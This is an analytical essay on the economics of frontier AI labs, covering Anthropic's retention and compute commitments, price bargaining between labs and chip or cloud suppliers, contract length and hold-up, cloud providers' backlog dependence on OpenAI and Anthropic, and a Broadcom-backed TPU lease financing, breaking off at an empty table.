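A lab can keep a customer after replacing the model that first attracted them. Someone who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has connected it to their files and learned how to work with it, and Anthropic can replace the underlying model without asking them to change anything. The new model therefore starts with existing customers, a benefit that the single-model formula leaves out.

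Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total, even after counting those who left. This is strong evidence that customers found more uses for the product, but it comes from a year in which coding agents were spreading rapidly. It doesn't show how many customers would stay if a rival offered something clearly better for less.

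A developer's own products can also drive customers away. After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, a competitor to the contract-review company Spellbook, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI. Large customers like Spellbook matter to Anthropic, whose five biggest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Enterprise contracts offer firmer protection, but so far they cover little of the business. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Its contracted future revenue rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, which equals about two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI is also shifting toward business customers.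 Its sales to them doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue.

### The commitments that future sales must cover

Anthropic's own commitments last much longer. By early November they totaled about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045.

Part of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is flexible. Tully examined seven compute and equipment contracts worth $630 billion in the first version of the filing and found that 70% of their value was non-cancellable. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects a further $150–175 billion of compute payments that aren't in the $895.4 billion.

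OpenAI's total is much less certain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure is more than a year old, and without a public filing it is hard to tell how much is binding.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the $69.8 billion due in the following 12 months about twice over. After that, payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If compute spending stayed at its third-quarter share of 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to make those payments, roughly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

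Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars. Williams thinks Anthropic will manage this easily if sales keep growing exponentially but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code is nearing saturation. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 23% in three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Growth was much faster in the spring, but even half the July-to-October rate would take annualised revenue past $200 billion by the end of 2028.

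## Who sets the price between suppliers and labs?

Small changes in the price of compute can decide whether a lab makes money. If Anthropic had paid 10% less for compute in the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss would have become a profit, and its suppliers would have lost almost $1 billion in revenue. The price depends on what each side could do without the other.

### The range for a deal

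A supplier won't accept less than the capacity costs it, or less than the capacity would earn in its next-best use, whichever is higher. A lab won't pay more than its next-best supplier charges, or more than the compute earns it, whichever is lower. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal:

P = F + b × (C − F)

F is the lowest price the supplier will accept, C is the highest price the lab will pay, and b is the share of the gap between them that goes to the supplier, from 0 to 1. John Nash's 1950 bargaining model gives each side half the gap when their bargaining positions are equal. In practice, the side that can wait longer tends to get more, which puts a supplier with an empty building or a lab that is turning customers away at a disadvantage.

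The table applies this to one gigawatt of Google's TPUs for a year. The $15 billion and $6 billion offers are invented, and the other figures come from the earlier cost and revenue estimates.

| Situation | Floor | Ceiling | Price if they split the gap equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google has no other use for the capacity; other clouds charge $11bn | $7.7bn | $11bn | $9.4bn |
| Google could sell the systems instead | $9.7bn | $11bn | $10.4bn |
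| No other cloud has capacity; another lab offers Google $15bn | $15bn | $18bn | $16.5bn |
| Google has already built the gigawatt and has no other customer; another cloud offers the lab $6bn | $1.3bn | $6bn | $3.7bn |

The $18 billion ceiling is the $26 billion a year of Claude sales per gigawatt on Amazon's Bedrock, minus the roughly 30% of revenue that Anthropic spends on things other than research and serving customers. It applies only to inference. Research compute brings in no revenue yet, so its ceiling depends on what the lab expects from its next model and how much money investors will provide.

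In the last row, Google has already paid for the chips and the building, so switching the machines off would save only power and upkeep. A gigawatt that cost the same to build can therefore rent for either $3.7 billion or $16.5 billion.

SemiAnalysis's rough 2025 estimates put Google's cost for a TPU at $1.01 an hour below the cost of a GB200. In Google and Anthropic's first large deal, by those estimates, Google got 32 cents of the difference and Anthropic got 69. Patel and colleagues note that the price was at the low end of what they had heard Google was charging outsiders. They expected a discount for a customer that orders so much and whose engineers help improve the chips and software. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it keeps an interest in some of Anthropic's 69 cents.

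### Buying from several suppliers

A lab that can use only one kind of chip will accept a high price if it has to, because its alternatives are poor. Anthropic has run its models on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs for years, and trained Opus 4.5 on more than one of them, so it can ask Google, Amazon and a GPU cloud to bid for the same work. Google and Meta, the other leading users of TPUs, are also among the largest buyers of GPUs, as CoreWeave's Nick Robbins pointed out at The Information's event in spring 2026.

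Anthropic's spread of suppliers helps it most when it negotiates for the next gigawatt, and two accounts seem to overstate the freedom it gives. Converge Digest argues that Anthropic no longer depends on any single supply bottleneck, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* calls its contracts with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX "genuine supply optionality". Anthropic could choose among suppliers before it signed, but about 70% of the value of the large contracts Tully examined is non-cancellable. If a cheaper supplier appears in 2028, Anthropic can move only the work it hasn't already committed.

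Competition among suppliers also differs across the three kinds of chip. Dozens of clouds rent out Nvidia GPUs, so a lab can use one cloud's offer to bargain with another. For TPUs, a lab can go to Google or a few partners such as Fluidstack, and from 2027 to Oracle. Google explored placing TPUs with CoreWeave and Crusoe in 2025, but The Information reports that most of those talks did not lead to a deal. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius, which has stayed with Nvidia, expects more variety in chips eventually, because several companies are writing cloud software that would let developers switch between them. If that software works, smaller customers could get some of the bargaining power that Anthropic built with its own engineers.

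### Designing a chip

A lab can also threaten to replace its supplier's chip with its own. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom agreed to develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators. They showed the first, an inference chip called Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the chip went from initial design to the version sent for manufacturing in nine months, and that samples were running one of its coding models at the intended speed and power in laboratory tests. It also said the chip would do "substantially" more work per watt than the best existing chips, but gave no figure.

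OpenAI planned the first deployment of Jalapeño chips for the end of 2026, with Microsoft and other partners. In early December it was still unclear whether any of the chips were serving customers.

Anthropic is much further behind. In July, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that its chip project was at an early stage. Anthropic hadn't decided what the chip would do or how powerful it would be, and could still drop the idea. It had hired Clive Chan, an engineer from OpenAI's chip effort.

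In August Anthropic confirmed that it was hiring a chip team but, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude*, gave no timeline and didn't say whether it would manufacture the chips itself. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) predicts that the chip will be for inference, like OpenAI's. It is unclear whether the Samsung talks have produced any results.

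The design cost is not much of an obstacle to a lab making its own chip. Industry sources told Reuters that an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars to design, The Standard reports. If a lab's own chip cut the cost of a gigawatt of equipment by 10% from $35 billion, the lab would save $3.5 billion per gigawatt and recover the design cost after about a seventh of a gigawatt.

The larger risk is that the chip arrives late or performs badly. RTÉ's report on the OpenAI–Broadcom agreement noted that Microsoft's and Meta's chips had reportedly suffered delays or failed to match Nvidia's. A lab with its own design still needs a factory, memory, a building and power, so it gains leverage over Nvidia but is still exposed to a general shortage. It also depends on Broadcom, which earns a high margin too.

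Suppliers can judge how serious a lab's threat to build its own chips is. OpenAI's working samples probably give it some leverage in negotiations for 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's chip plans, which had not produced a design, are unlikely to have lowered the price of anything it signed in 2026.

### Did the threat of TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

In November 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet without running any TPUs, because Nvidia feared losing it as a customer. They argued that Nvidia prefers investing in its largest customers to cutting prices, because lower prices would reduce its gross margin and alarm its shareholders.

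That motive is plausible. Suppose Nvidia sells a customer $35 billion of equipment that cost $8.75 billion to make, a gross margin of 75%. If it cut the price by $10 billion, the margin would fall to 65%, and other customers would ask for the same discount. If it kept the price and bought $10 billion of the customer's shares instead, its margin would stay at 75%.

The 30% appears to come from counting such an investment as a discount. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt, or about 29% of a $35 billion equipment bill.

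But OpenAI would have had to give Nvidia shares in return for the money. The true discount is:

Discount = (I − V) / E

- I is the amount Nvidia invests.
- V is what other investors would have paid for the same shares.
- E is the price of the equipment.

If other investors would have paid the full $10 billion for the shares, the discount is zero, because OpenAI could have sold the shares to them and bought the same chips. If they would have paid $8 billion, the discount is 6%. It reaches 29% only if no one else would have paid anything for the shares.

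Later events suggest that the discount was small. The letter of intent wasn't binding. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round, and SoftBank, an investment company that wasn't selling OpenAI any GPUs, invested the same amount at the same valuation. Nvidia therefore doesn't seem to have overpaid for its shares. Even if those shares were worthless, the $30 billion would amount to a 9% discount on 10 gigawatts.

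The argument still has some merit. OpenAI needed enormous sums and might not have found another $100 billion at any reasonable price, so an investor willing to provide that much was valuable. But this is a benefit of financing, and it is hard to express as a percentage.

Any saving is also hard to credit to TPUs in particular, because in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI was also designing its own chip with Broadcom and negotiating with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. AMD's deal is a much clearer case of a discount. It gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips and met other targets. OpenAI receives AMD's shares for almost nothing, whereas in Nvidia's deal it sells its own shares. Competition between chip designers did get OpenAI better terms, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it saved 30% on its Nvidia fleet.

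### What scarcity gives the supplier

Alternative suppliers are little help to a lab if none of them has capacity. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who says that when compute runs short, Anthropic's remaining options are to limit use, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute contracts in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes this as partly a scheduling problem, since a lab's customers may be ready before its cheaper long-term capacity is.

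The 40% gap between one-year and six-year rents for the GB300 is a rough measure of the premium. With that discount on its short-term compute, Anthropic would have saved $2.0 billion, and its compute spending would have been 46% of revenue instead of 58%. The share was 48% in the second quarter, so the premium could account for the whole increase. This estimate assumes that Anthropic's prices resemble those of one Nvidia chip, and it ignores any short-term compute in the second quarter.

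Part of the premium comes from the supplier's risk rather than the shortage. A supplier with a one-year customer has to find another the next year, possibly at a lower rent. In the $35 billion example, shortening the payment period from five years to three raised the break-even rent by 40% with no shortage. But the H100's one-year rent rose by almost 40% in the five months to March 2026, which is difficult to explain without a shortage.

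Even Google, which has its own TPUs, rents GPUs from SpaceX. A lab has little bargaining power in threatening to leave SpaceX while Google is also looking for capacity.

A gigawatt of working computing capacity needs chips, memory, power and a finished building at the same time, and whoever controls the scarcest of these can charge the most. Former cryptocurrency miners became attractive partners in 2025 because they already had power connections, and server makers gained from the memory shortage of early 2026. A cloud provider that has to buy or lease all of these may charge its customers record rents and keep little of the money, as CoreWeave has.

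### The cost of moving a model

A lab can copy a finished model to another company's computers fairly easily, but running it well there is harder because the lab's engineers have written low-level code for a particular chip and decided how to split the model among many of those chips. Google can link up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs directly, while rival systems usually link 64 or 72 chips, so a way of splitting the model that works well on one system may work badly on another. The engineers must then check that the model's answers are still as good.

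The SemiAnalysis figures suggest that if Anthropic's engineers got the TPUs to 40% of their peak speed, Google could raise the price from $1.60 an hour to about $3.30 before the GB300 became the cheaper choice. At 30%, the limit would be about $2.50. Tuning its software for TPUs lowers Anthropic's costs but also raises the price Google could charge it.

### Hold-up and long contracts

In what economists call the hold-up problem, one side makes an investment that is worth much more with a particular partner than with anyone else. Once it has spent the money, the partner can demand better terms, because the investor would lose much of the investment's value by walking away.

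A supplier faces the same danger. Suppose it builds the $35 billion gigawatt at a remote site for one lab, expecting rent of $11.9 billion a year. Once the machines are running, the lab offers only $7 billion. The supplier owes its landlord $1.8 billion either way, and refusing would save it only $1.3 billion on power and upkeep. If no other customer wants the site, the supplier is better off accepting, even though it will never recover its investment. Unless it has protection, a supplier that expects this won't build, and the lab won't get the capacity it needs.

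A long contract fixes the terms before either side invests. Paul Joskow, an economist at MIT, tested whether companies use contracts this way in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987). He compared the length of nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities, all in force in 1979, with how much the two sides depended on each other.

He used three signs of dependence. The first was whether the power plant stood next to the mine, in which case neither had a good alternative. The second was the region, because eastern utilities could choose among many mines and transport routes, while western ones had fewer options and often built their boilers for a particular kind of coal. The third was the yearly tonnage, since a supplier would struggle to find a new buyer for a very large amount.

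All three were associated with longer contracts. Agreements for plants next to a mine ran more than a decade longer than otherwise similar ones, and western contracts ran roughly a decade longer than eastern ones. Dependence may not have caused the difference, because companies that wanted a long relationship may have chosen to build next to a mine. But the pattern is what the hold-up explanation predicts, and it appears in a large sample of real contracts.

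Compute contracts also tend to be longer when the supplier would find it harder to reuse the assets for another customer. SpaceX bought its GPUs for xAI's own training, and many other customers could use them, so it risked little by letting Anthropic cancel on 90 days' notice. Broadcom's TPU systems are for one customer and need specialised software, and Anthropic leases them for five years. TeraWulf's Kentucky campus can't be moved, and its lease is for 20 years.

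These are only a few contracts, and there are other reasons for their lengths. A coal plant runs for decades, but a chip may be obsolete in seven years, so nobody would sign a 20-year lease on one. Lenders also insist on long contracts before they finance equipment, although partly because they fear the same squeeze.

In 2026 labs were more exposed to hold-up than suppliers were, because a supplier that lost a customer could usually find another at a higher price. In a glut, suppliers would be more exposed. Both sides therefore have a reason to sign long-term contracts, which fix the lab's price during the shortage and protect the supplier if a glut follows. The supplier can ask for a high fixed price in return, so a lab that signs when prices peak may overpay for years.

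A lab can also avoid cloud price increases at renewal by owning or controlling the capacity itself. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace much of its short-term compute with its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Anthropic would then have to pay for the sites and equipment even if it no longer needed them.

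## How much of the suppliers' business depends on OpenAI and Anthropic?

A long contract protects a supplier only while the customer can pay, and most of the largest compute contracts are with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 The Information reported that the two companies accounted for about half of the roughly $2 trillion combined backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Anthropic alone made up more than 40% of Google's backlog, according to The Decoder's summary.

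Backlog is revenue that customers have committed to but the supplier hasn't yet earned. A lab can therefore account for most of a supplier's backlog but only a small part of its current sales.

### Three different shares

Suppose a cloud's annual revenue rises from $100 billion to $130 billion, and one lab's payments rise from $5 billion to $20 billion. The lab has also signed for $200 billion of the cloud's $500 billion backlog. The lab then accounts for 15% of current revenue, 50% of revenue growth and 40% of the backlog. Excluding the lab's payments, the cloud's revenue grew by 16%, about half the overall rate of 30%.

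The table gives the latest figures for the real suppliers. A share is "disclosed" if it follows directly from company accounts, "reported" if it relies on a press report, and "estimated" if it needs further assumptions. A dash means there is no usable public figure.

| Supplier | Share of backlog | Share of current revenue | Share of revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 45–48%, both labs (estimated) | 16% of cloud revenue, OpenAI only (disclosed) | 34–47%, OpenAI only (estimated) |
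| Oracle | 47%, OpenAI only (reported) | – | – |
| Google | 21–35%, Anthropic only (estimated) | 27%, both labs (estimated, probably too high) | 40–53%, both labs (estimated, probably too high) |
| Amazon | 42%, both labs (estimated) | At most 13%, Anthropic's compute only (estimated) | – |
| CoreWeave | – | – | – |
| Broadcom | –, but Anthropic owes $161.2bn on leases (disclosed) | – | – |

### The labs' share of the backlog

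The backlogs have grown a lot since May. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its commercial backlog at $677 billion at the end of September. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) puts the backlog of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, at $578 billion. Alphabet had $567.7 billion, including the Crux AI contract. Oracle had $638 billion, according to the latest figures collected in August by *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026). The four backlogs total about $2.46 trillion.

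The labs' part of it has to be pieced together:

| Supplier | Total backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677bn | $281bn | $45bn | 48% |
| Oracle | $638bn | $300bn | – | 47% |
| Amazon | $578bn | $132bn | $110bn | 42% |
| Google | $568bn | – | $121–200bn | 21–35% |
| All four | $2,461bn | $713bn | $276–355bn | 40–43% |

Anthropic's figures are the minimum payments in its IPO filing, except for the $200 billion, which is the reported value of its broader plan with Google. OpenAI's figures are less certain. According to a Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives, Microsoft said that OpenAI made up 45% of its $625 billion backlog at the end of 2025, which comes to $281 billion. Microsoft has since earned at least about $22 billion from OpenAI, and subtracting this would lower the two labs' share of Microsoft's backlog from 48% to 45%.

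The Information found that OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of Amazon's AWS backlog, as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*. That backlog includes the $364 billion Amazon had at the end of March and a $100 billion Anthropic contract signed in April. Half of the $464 billion total is about $232 billion, and subtracting the Anthropic contract leaves about $132 billion for OpenAI.

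The labs' share of the suppliers' business therefore seems to have fallen from about half to about two fifths, mostly because the suppliers' total business grew. The current share would be higher if OpenAI has signed large unreported contracts since the spring.

Estimates of Anthropic's share of Google's backlog vary the most, from 21% to over 40%. The original "over 40%" came from dividing $200 billion by the backlog of just over $460 billion that Alphabet announced for March. The same $200 billion is only 35% of the September backlog, and the $121.3 billion that Anthropic must pay is 21% of it. The true share could be above 21%, because Google's backlog may also include TPU systems that will end up with Anthropic.

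The labs' share of CoreWeave's backlog is hard to estimate. The backlog was around $55 billion in February, before Meta ordered another $21 billion of capacity. Meta's two orders total $35.2 billion, so CoreWeave may depend on Meta as much as on OpenAI or Anthropic. Broadcom depends on both labs, since it leases TPU systems to Anthropic and is developing OpenAI's chip, but the value of the OpenAI work isn't public.

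### What the labs pay now

Microsoft has published the best evidence on current revenue. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, and American accounting rules require companies to disclose dealings with related parties. In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI, or 11.2% of its cloud revenue. MZ (2026), who spent most of nine years at Microsoft selling its Azure cloud service and still owns its shares, points out that this includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. OpenAI therefore probably spent a few billion dollars less than that on computing with Microsoft.

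The bill has since grown quickly. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft made $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September, more than it made from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licences and Surface devices. That is a rate of $40 billion a year.

The same $10 billion is 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, 16% of its $63.9 billion cloud revenue, or 30% of the $33.2 billion that Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives for Azure. The 30% somewhat overstates Azure's dependence, because Azure's revenue may not include all of the revenue-sharing payments. The 11% is a poor guide to the cloud business's dependence, because total revenue includes sales of Windows and Xbox games.

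dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6.0 billion in June. That is about 66 days of bills at the quarter's rate. MZ calculated 91 days for June by comparing the debt with the whole year's revenue, but acknowledges that this method overstates the number of days when bills are rising.

Amazon and Google publish nothing comparable, but Anthropic's accounts put an upper limit on what it could have paid them. Its compute bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion. If SpaceX collected its full rent of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic had about $6.2 billion left for all its other suppliers. That would be 13% of AWS's $46 billion revenue if it all went to Amazon, or 20% of Google Cloud's if it all went to Google.

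For Google, MZ uses an estimate by the bank UBS that the labs will provide 27% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026. In the third quarter, 27% would have been $8.3 billion, well above the $6.2 billion that Anthropic could have paid at most in compute bills. Other payments could explain some of the gap. OpenAI also rents from Google, Google keeps a share of the Claude sales it hosts, and a lab that buys TPU systems wouldn't record the whole price as that quarter's compute cost. But Anthropic's $6.2 billion also covered payments to Amazon, Microsoft and others, so UBS's figure looks too high.

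### Why the 69% figure is wrong

MZ found that a single mistake led some commentators to claim that OpenAI accounts for 69% of the growth in Microsoft's cloud business and that the business grew by only 8% without OpenAI.

OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. Over the same year, revenue at Intelligent Cloud, the segment that then included Azure, grew by $24.8 billion, from $95.6 billion to $120.4 billion. OpenAI's payments equal 69% of that increase, but OpenAI would have accounted for 69% of the growth only if it had paid Microsoft nothing in 2024.

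The correct formula is:

Share of growth = (B₁ − B₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

- B₁ and B₀ are the customer's payments this year and last year.
- R₁ and R₀ are the supplier's revenue in the same two years.

The 8% contains the same error, since it removes OpenAI from 2025 but leaves it in 2024. MZ estimates that OpenAI paid Microsoft between $6 billion and $13 billion in 2024, which changes both results a great deal:

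| OpenAI's payments in 2024 | OpenAI's share of 2025 growth | Growth of the rest of the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 8% |
| $6bn | 45% | 15% |
| $13bn | 17% | 25% |

The range is wide because Microsoft didn't disclose OpenAI's payments before the two companies restructured their partnership in October 2025. MZ estimated the 2024 payments by working backwards from the 2025 bill.

MZ also estimated how much OpenAI contributed to Microsoft's cloud growth in fiscal 2026. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* gives cloud revenue of $168.9 billion for fiscal 2025, and OpenAI's 11.2% share implies about $215 billion for fiscal 2026. If OpenAI's payments rose from $10–15 billion to $24.1 billion, the increase accounted for 20–31% of the growth. MZ's range extends to 46% when the increase is measured against a narrower part of the cloud business.

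This share appears to be rising. In the latest quarter, Microsoft's cloud revenue was $14.8 billion higher than a year earlier. OpenAI's payments averaged $6.0 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 and rose during the year, so they were probably around $3–5 billion in the first quarter. A rise from that level to $10 billion would account for 34–47% of the growth in Microsoft's cloud revenue. Without OpenAI, that revenue would have grown by 17–22% instead of 30%. That is still healthy growth for a business of this size, but OpenAI's contribution is now much closer to what critics describe than it was a year ago.

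The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* gives a figure that is easy to confuse with the 69%. The 70% is OpenAI's reported share of Microsoft's AI revenue, which excludes Office subscriptions and ordinary cloud computing, so it doesn't conflict with the 11.2%.

### When backlog becomes revenue

Companies disclose the timing of their backlogs in different ways:

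| Supplier | Backlog | When it expects the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, late 2025 | $523bn | 10% within 12 months, another 30% within 36 |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | $678bn | 30% within 12 months |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | $519.5bn | Just over 50% within 24 months |
| Amazon, June 2026 | $496bn | No percentage; average remaining life of 6.4 years |

A very large contract can add little revenue at first. In September 2025, Microsoft had a commercial backlog of $392 billion and expected to earn about 40% of it, or $157 billion, within a year. Three months later, after OpenAI had committed to spend another $250 billion on Azure, the backlog was $625 billion, but Microsoft expected to earn only 25% of it, or $156 billion, within a year.

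For Amazon, MZ works out how long the newly added contracts must be. The average remaining life of the AWS backlog rose from 4.0 years in June 2025, when it was $195 billion, to 6.4 years in June 2026, when it was $496 billion. If the old contracts still average 4.0 years, the new ones must average much more than 6.4:

L = (B₁ × L₁ − B₀ × L₀) / (B₁ − B₀)

- L is the average remaining life of the added contracts.
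- B₁ and L₁ are the new backlog and its average remaining life.
- B₀ and L₀ are the old backlog and its average remaining life.

Amazon's new contracts average (496 × 6.4 − 195 × 4.0) / 301, or about 7.95 years. This assumes that Amazon measured the average the same way both times, and that the old backlog neither shrank nor aged during the year. It clearly did both, but this doesn't change the answer much. If the old backlog had fallen to $155 billion with 3.2 years left, the new contracts would average 7.85 years. Even if Amazon had earned half of the old backlog within the year, they would average about 7.

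MZ treats the eight years as the average wait until Amazon earns the money. If a customer spends evenly over a ten-year contract, the average wait is five years. For the average to reach eight years, the customer's spending would have to grow by about 61% a year. A $100 billion contract would then bring in about $0.5 billion in the first year, $8.5 billion over the first five years and $38 billion in the tenth. MZ recalls that spending on Azure contracts was also concentrated in the later years, because customers committed to projects they would start years later and negotiated discounts based on the total.

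But the remaining contract life that Amazon reports may simply be the time until the contracts end. A new ten-year contract would then count as ten years no matter when the customer spends the money. Anthropic's April contract runs for ten years, so a few such contracts mixed with shorter ones could produce an average of eight years even with level spending. Spread evenly over eight years, the $301 billion added to the backlog would bring in about $38 billion a year. The disclosure shows that Amazon's new contracts are long, but it is weak evidence that nearly all the revenue comes at the end.

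Other evidence is mixed. According to the report Parekh quotes, OpenAI planned to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026 and $180 billion in 2029, which is growth of 59% a year, very close to MZ's 61%. But Bishop (2026) reports in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS's revenue was running at $184 billion a year in September, and two years of 40% growth would take it to about $360 billion. AWS would struggle to add that much if the new contracts paid almost nothing before 2030. The actual path of spending is probably somewhere between level and MZ's steep curve.

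Customers have paid for very little of the AWS backlog in advance. Amazon held $24.9 billion of unearned revenue in June, which is money received for services it hadn't yet provided. Some of it came from Prime members, but even the whole amount equals only 5% of the backlog.

Google expects revenue from its backlog much sooner than other suppliers do. In June, Alphabet expected just over half of its backlog to become revenue within 24 months. That is about $130 billion a year, compared with the $99 billion a year Google Cloud was then bringing in. By September the expected share had risen above 55%. Part of the difference from other suppliers arises because Alphabet began including contracts of a year or less in early 2026. These contracts become revenue quickly, which raises the share due within 24 months, though Alphabet hasn't said how much they add to the backlog. Sales of TPU systems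 also bring revenue forward.

### Is Google the most exposed?

MZ thinks Google depends on the labs more than Microsoft or Amazon does. Google Cloud's June backlog was 5.2 times its annual revenue, the highest ratio of the three. If UBS is right that the labs account for 27% of Google Cloud's revenue, they also supplied 40–53% of its growth. Google expects to turn much of its backlog into revenue within two years, so losing a customer would soon reduce its revenue. Amazon's longest contracts have barely begun, so losing one would hurt its plans for the 2030s more than its current revenue.

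The growth estimate has the same weakness as the revenue estimate. 27% of Google Cloud's $24.8 billion in second-quarter revenue would be $6.7 billion, which is more than Anthropic's $5.6 billion compute bill with all suppliers that quarter. The 40–53% estimate is also right only if the labs paid Google about $0.8–2.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and nobody outside the companies knows what they paid.

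MZ also argues that Google's two-year forecast depends on a single unnamed customer, clearly Anthropic. The contracts don't seem large enough for that. Google expects at least $308 billion from its cloud backlog over the 24 months from September. Anthropic's minimum payments average $16.5 billion a year, so two years of them would make up 11% of that total. Even the reported $200 billion, spread evenly over five years, would provide only $80 billion in two years, or 26%. Anthropic may also be the final user of some of the TPU systems that Google sells to others, but most of the revenue must come from elsewhere.

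Oracle, which MZ's comparison leaves out, looks more exposed than Google. OpenAI's reported $300 billion contract is nearly half of Oracle's current backlog and more than twice its backlog a year earlier, about $138 billion. Payments under the contract start in 2027. When Oracle last gave the timing of its backlog, it expected 60% to become revenue more than three years later, so it depends on OpenAI's finances at the end of the decade as well as today.

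When asked about concentration, suppliers usually reply that they have many other customers. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that the company's $392 billion backlog covered numerous products and "customers of all sizes", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. That backlog had an average duration of about two years and did not yet include OpenAI's $250 billion commitment. When an analyst asked a few months later about OpenAI's 45% share of the backlog, Hood pointed to the other 55%.

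The 55% of Microsoft's backlog that didn't come from OpenAI was about $344 billion, more than the whole backlog of $298 billion a year earlier. With that much business from other customers, Microsoft would survive losing OpenAI. But the $344 billion included $30 billion that Anthropic had committed to in November. The rest was only about 5% larger than the previous year's total. Growth from customers other than the two labs was higher than 5%, because the previous year's total already included some business from OpenAI, but the two labs still account for most of the increase.

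Evans makes a different version of the argument, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic have many business customers of their own, including two million at OpenAI, so a cloud that depends on a lab also depends indirectly on those customers. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody is using the computing capacity, but weaker evidence that the labs can pay for it, because a lab with millions of customers can still spend more than they pay it, as OpenAI does. The argument works better for Anthropic, whose sales already cover its compute bill.

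Jassy expects customers to use several models. He thinks six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*. If he's right, a cloud that hosts many models could keep a customer who switches from Claude to another model. This would protect Amazon's hosting revenue more than the revenue from its long-term contracts with labs, because the lab that gained those customers wouldn't take over the old lab's promise to pay.

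The four clouds also can't spread this risk among themselves. All four have thousands of customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are each very large customers of three of them, so trouble at either lab would affect several suppliers at once.

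## Who bears the loss if a large customer cannot pay?

When a lab stops paying, the loss often falls on someone other than the company that made or runs the chips. Outside investors may have paid for the machines, and a financially stronger company may have promised to cover the rent. One well-documented case is the purchase of more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, announced in June by Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone (Broadcom, 2026).

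### The TPU lease

Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, set up a special purpose vehicle, a company created for one transaction. Quartz (2026) reports that the vehicle buys chips mostly with debt and partly with its shareholders' money. It leases the chips to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.

Lenders committed $34.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, they pay it out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment they could seize. The debt has three classes:

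| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Does Broadcom back it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom has promised to cover what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion, an arrangement called a backstop.

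Suppose Anthropic stops paying after two years, when the vehicle has repaid 40% of each class of debt. The vehicle still owes $18 billion to the A lenders and $2.7 billion to the B lenders.

| Price of the racks | A lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
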